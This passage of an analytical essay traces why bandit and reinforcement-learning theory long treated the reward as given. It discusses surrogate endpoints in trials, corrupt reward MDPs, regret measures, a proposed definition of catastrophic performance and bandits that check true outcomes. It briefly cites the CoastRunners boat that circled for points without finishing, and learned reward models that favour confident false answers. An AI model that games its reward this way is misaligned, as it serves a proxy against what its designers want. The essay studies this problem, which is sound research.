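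One likely reason this experience did not reach bandit theory is that the theory had little contact with real trials, so theorists did not have to choose an endpoint. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) notes that nobody had yet applied the bandit model to an actual clinical trial, although trials were its original motivation. It quotes the statistician Peter Armitage, who suspected that either theoreticians "have got hold of the wrong problem" or practitioners had neglected the theory, or both.

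The problem would have been hard to miss in clinical trials that used bandit algorithms to assign treatments. A bandit algorithm needs a result before it assigns the next patients, which favors quick surrogate measures over survival. An algorithm that assigned prostate cancer patients by tumor shrinkage would have moved them toward the high dose, where survival was worse.

It is well documented that the early rewards were real payoffs, at least for Robbins's coins. This explains how the convention of taking the reward as given began, but not why it lasted once the failures of surrogates were common knowledge among medical statisticians.

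### No theorem without a link

A second possible reason is that only negative results can be proved if the observed reward r̂ may differ arbitrarily from the true reward r*. An example is the no-free-lunch theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupt reward MDPs.

Any positive theorem has to assume some link between the observed reward and the true one, and a link that suits a faulty sensor may not suit a misleading click rate. Robbins needed only that each source of payoffs, such as a coin, have an average. A theorist who assumes the reward is correct can therefore prove one result that covers advertising, drug trials and slot machines, without treating them separately as a theorist who doubts the reward must.

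However, theorists routinely assume independent draws, bounded rewards or linear models. Since 2017 they have also assumed corruption budgets, safe states and false readings that differ noticeably from neighboring ones. Each of these newer assumptions led to a positive result, so the difficulty was not prohibitive. The no-free-lunch theorem for rewards also came too late to have discouraged earlier work, though researchers could have grasped its main idea without a proof.

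In 2018, Lykouris and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts to include corruption in online learning, the field to which bandits belong. One was a 2014 paper by Seldin and Slivkins, which let an adversary contaminate some of the data. The adversary had to choose the contamination in advance and could not shrink the gap between arms by more than half, so the best arm still looked best. The other was the work on privacy by Gajane and colleagues, in which the learner knows how feedback relates to reward. Neither model covers a company that receives misleading clicks and does not know how they relate to purchases.

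### A choice left to users and engineers

The field's texts support a simpler explanation: theorists regarded the reward as somebody else's decision. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* leaves the reward for the user to define, and Singh and colleagues noted in 2009 that the theory postpones the question of where rewards come from. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* says that what a bandit algorithm should optimize "will vary with the particular application". A gambler may care about the long-run average or a discounted total, while a doctor running a trial has to balance treating patients against gathering data. These options all concern how to combine payoffs, and the survey does not discuss whether a payoff measures the right thing.

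The same division of labor appears in trial design. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) shows how to choose the number of patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. The classical calculation gives about 380 patients when the endpoint is a reduction in blood pressure. Before the calculation starts, cardiologists have to determine whether lower blood pressure means fewer strokes.

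Simulators and benchmarks made it even easier to ignore the choice of reward. A video game comes with a score, and researchers can compare algorithms on that score without deciding what good play is. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues used a now common scale on which an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a human player scores 1. In CoastRunners, a boat that circled a lagoon without finishing the race scored 20 percent more than human players, which would be at least 1.2 on this scale.

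The division of labor explains why theorists did not choose rewards, but not why they seldom calculated how much harm a bad choice would do. An engineer who has to choose a reward needs to know this, and theorists did similar calculations for other choices that they left to users. Results on misspecified linear bandits, for example, show how much regret to expect if a linear model is wrong by ε. There is little evidence that the division of labor discouraged theorists from doing the same for rewards.

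### Regret has no threshold for harm

Measuring performance by regret may also have made wrong rewards look less serious than they are. Regret is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value an agent achieves, so it doesn't show whether the agent did better or worse than no agent at all. Suppose the best policy has a value of 10 in each of two tasks, and an agent achieves 5 in both. Its regret is 5 in both. If the value without any agent would have been 2 in the first task and 7.8 in the second, the agent improved matters in the first and did harm in the second.

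In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticize the field's measures on these grounds and propose two other reference values. Both are averages over what the designer does not know when deciding whether to deploy an agent. These unknowns include facts about the world and the designer's own preferences, which the designer could in principle write down but has not had time to.

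The *baseline value* V₀ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot.

The *orthogonal value* V⊥ supplies the scale. It is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence is independent of r* and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

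V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 0 the agent does no better than no agent, and at η = 1 it has wiped out the actual world's entire advantage over an unrelated one. The definition makes sense only if V₀ is above V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be normal, because people have long improved their surroundings and would continue to do so. Evolution has also fitted human preferences to the world, for example to the amount of oxygen in the air.

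#### A grid with one good place and one bad place

Their worked example is a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. One cell is the best place to be and another is the worst, and each is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid. The reward is close to 1 near the best cell, close to −1 near the worst cell, and close to 0 far from both.

Past human activity has already brought the state fairly close to the best cell, usually to within about ten steps. If nobody deploys the agent, people keep improving things. On each step, the state moves one cell closer to the best cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value has two parts:

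- about 4.1 from the starting state, if it never changed;
- about 3.7 from the improvements that people would go on to make.

Together they give V₀ ≈ 7.8. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a sequence of states independent of r* is as likely to be near the worst cell as near the best, which makes its expected reward zero on every step. An agent with a value of 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, and one with a value of 0 is 1-catastrophic.

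#### Other reference values

Marklund and colleagues also review the reference values that earlier work used.

| Reference value | What it measures | Why it does not identify a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | The return of the best policy | An agent can fall short of it and still be useful |
| Worst case | The return of a capable agent that minimizes r* | The usual worry is an agent with an unrelated goal, not a malicious one |
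| Random actions | The return of an agent that acts at random | This is almost harmless in some environments and disastrous in others |
| Unrelated goal | The return of a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal | It depends on what such an agent would achieve, which is not obvious |
| Chosen policy | The return of a policy that the analyst selects | The policy may be very good, and a single value gives no scale |

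Regret is usually measured against the best possible value, even in work on wrong rewards. Everitt and colleagues used ordinary regret for corrupt reward MDPs. Fluri and colleagues (2025), who study learned reward functions, divide regret by the difference between the best and worst possible values. If the best is 10 and the worst is −10, an agent that lowers the value from 7.8 to 0 has a normalized regret of only 0.5.

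Some earlier work did compare agents with inaction, which is close to the baseline value. Methods for limiting side effects, for instance, penalize an agent for departing from what would have happened if it had done nothing. But they use inaction to restrain the agent, not to measure how well it did. A 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy compares an agent that can hand decisions to a person with one that always does so.

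#### Minecraft and the choice of programming language

Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would call a bad position on a grid a catastrophe, so they turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. In their example, a person has spent a long time building a city in a world of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. The person can then deploy an agent to help.

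A Python program needs only 12 symbols, apart from a fixed opening and closing, to describe the distribution that makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely. A world drawn from it is almost certainly rubble. Another very short program describes a world filled with air. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could describe a city worth having, or something the person detests, such as a city of giant spiders. The simplest distribution, whatever it is, therefore means the loss of the city, and the orthogonal value is far below the baseline but well above the worst case.

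Which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the shortest program produces the person's ideal city, and the orthogonal value might then be the highest possible. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect all common ones to give similar results.

They also prove a result that holds in every language. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program for an object x, C(p) the length of the shortest program for a distribution p, and k the number of symbols in the language's alphabet. Then

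p(x) ≤ k^−(C(x) − C(p) − 2 log C(p) − c),

where the logarithm has base k and c is a constant. With 100 symbols, a distribution of length 12 and a city that takes 1,000 symbols to describe, the probability of that city is at most about 100^−(987 − c). This is negligible unless c, which depends on the language, is itself close to 1,000.

But the person would probably be happy with many different cities, and the bound is weaker for a set of objects than for a single object. In this example, the bound is the share of programs that produce a member of the set, multiplied by at least 10²⁶, so it is informative only if good cities are extraordinarily rare among the outputs of programs. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether there is a deeper reason why very simple states are seldom desirable.

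The definition is also limited because it averages over outcomes. In the grid, an agent that leaves the value at 7.8 nine times out of ten and reduces it to 0 otherwise has an expected value of about 7.0. So does an agent that always causes a loss of 0.8. Both are 0.1-catastrophic, although many people would be much more worried about the first.

#### Does this explain the delay?

The review by Marklund and colleagues documents how widely the field measures performance against the best policy. It is less clear that this practice kept anyone from asking about the reward. Regret in r* determines whether an agent is harmful, because an agent is harmful exactly when that regret exceeds the difference between the best case and the baseline. An agent whose regret in r* is small enough cannot be catastrophic. Everitt and colleagues could also state their problem in terms of regret, since they only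 had to calculate it from r* instead of r̂.

Regret obscures how bad a failure is. Theorists describe an algorithm with linear regret as one that fails to learn, whether it shows a slightly worse advert forever or destroys a city. This may have made the effects of a wrong reward look like another case of slow learning, but no source shows that theorists reasoned this way.

### How rarely did the question come up?

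Citation counts are only a rough measure of how much attention the question received. The Australian National University's research portal lists 42 Scopus citations for the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupt reward MDPs, which is modest for a paper that introduced a new model. To tell which line of work is larger, we would also need a Scopus count from the same date for the 2018 bandit paper by Lykouris and colleagues.

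The follow-up work suggests that theorists have preferred the bandit problem to corrupt reward MDPs. They improved or extended the bandit bounds in 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026, and several of their results match the lower bounds. Work on corrupt reward MDPs has mostly led to test environments and training methods, with few new regret bounds. But the adversary's budget runs out in the bandit problem, so we can infer little from its bounds about a reward that is wrong in every round.

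Research on partial monitoring and dueling bandits addresses how to learn about a reward from indirect evidence when the relation between the two is known, rather than whether the reward is right. Both settings distinguish the reward from the feedback the learner observes, which ordinary bandit theory does not. But in partial monitoring the learner knows the loss matrix, and in dueling bandits it usually knows how utilities determine the chance of winning a comparison.

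Bandit research on surrogate outcomes comes closer to asking whether the reward is right. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies recommendations whose real payoff arrives late. It describes an earlier method that optimizes a function of short-term outcomes instead of customer retention, assuming that those outcomes are perfect surrogates. The paper then drops that assumption. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) uses predicted rewards to reduce the noise in real ones. If the correlation between the two is ρ, about 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, or 36 percent when ρ is 0.8.

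#### Checking a few of the outcomes

*The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, October 2026) gives the clearest treatment. The learner sees a surrogate after every action and can then choose to see the primary outcome, at most B times in T rounds. Regret depends only on the primary outcome.

Their algorithm predicts the primary outcome from the surrogate and uses the outcomes it pays for to correct the prediction. If h is the prediction, Y the primary outcome and ρ now the probability of checking, the learner uses

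h + (Y − h)/ρ

when it checks, and h when it does not. Suppose the algorithm predicts that half of the visitors who click on advert A will buy, when in fact one in five does, and that it checks one visitor in ten. It records 5.5 for a purchase it checks, −4.5 for a checked visitor who does not buy, and 0.5 for everyone else. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 5.5 − 0.8 × 4.5) = 0.2, which is correct even though the prediction was not.

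For K actions and N candidate policies, the regret is of order

√(KT log N) · (1 + √(T/B)),

apart from logarithmic factors. In the advert example, take ten million visitors and two policies, always showing A and always showing B. Checking one visitor in 100 gives a regret on the order of 41,000 purchases, ignoring constants, whereas elimination on clicks alone loses about 290,000. With only 1,000 checks, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

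A surrogate can help even if it contains no information about which action is better. In another example from Lee and Kosorok, the primary outcome distinguishes two actions only in some rounds, and the surrogate identifies those rounds. Suppose one round in 200 is informative, and the learner can make at most 100 checks over a million rounds. A learner that decides whether to check before it sees the surrogate has an expected regret of at least 1,250 in the worse of two cases. One that waits for an informative round needs only one check, and its expected regret is about 0.5.

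This regret theorem holds even if the observed reward is entirely misleading, and it requires no assumption about how that surrogate relates to the goal. It does require that someone can measure the goal itself, at least occasionally. A company can count purchases, but nobody can measure as directly whether a house is clean or an answer is helpful.

#### Rewards learned from people

For goals of that kind, designers increasingly train a reward model on human judgments. The reward is then the output of a learning algorithm, with an error that researchers can estimate, so it is harder to treat as given. A theorist would naturally ask how that error affects regret, and Marklund and colleagues cite several recent answers. In 2021, Gleave and colleagues defined a distance between reward functions and used it to bound regret. In 2025, Fluri and colleagues showed that low training error does not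 guarantee low regret. The bounds for best-of-N sampling and for repairing a proxy through human comparisons come from the same period.

The timing fits the idea that learned rewards brought the question into regret analysis, but doesn't prove it. Everitt and colleagues motivated their 2017 paper mainly with faulty sensors, software bugs and a boat-racing game, not with learned reward models. The earliest of these problems also did not depend on human judgments, since surrogate measures had already misled doctors.

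Methods that learn a reward also assume that people's judgments reveal r*. Many of them infer D, the difference in true reward between two answers, from how often people prefer one to the other, using the same formula as the bound for repairing a proxy. If a confident tone leads raters to prefer a false answer to a correct one 73 percent of the time, that formula gives D = 1 in favor of the false answer. Further comparisons by the same raters make this estimate more precise without changing its sign.
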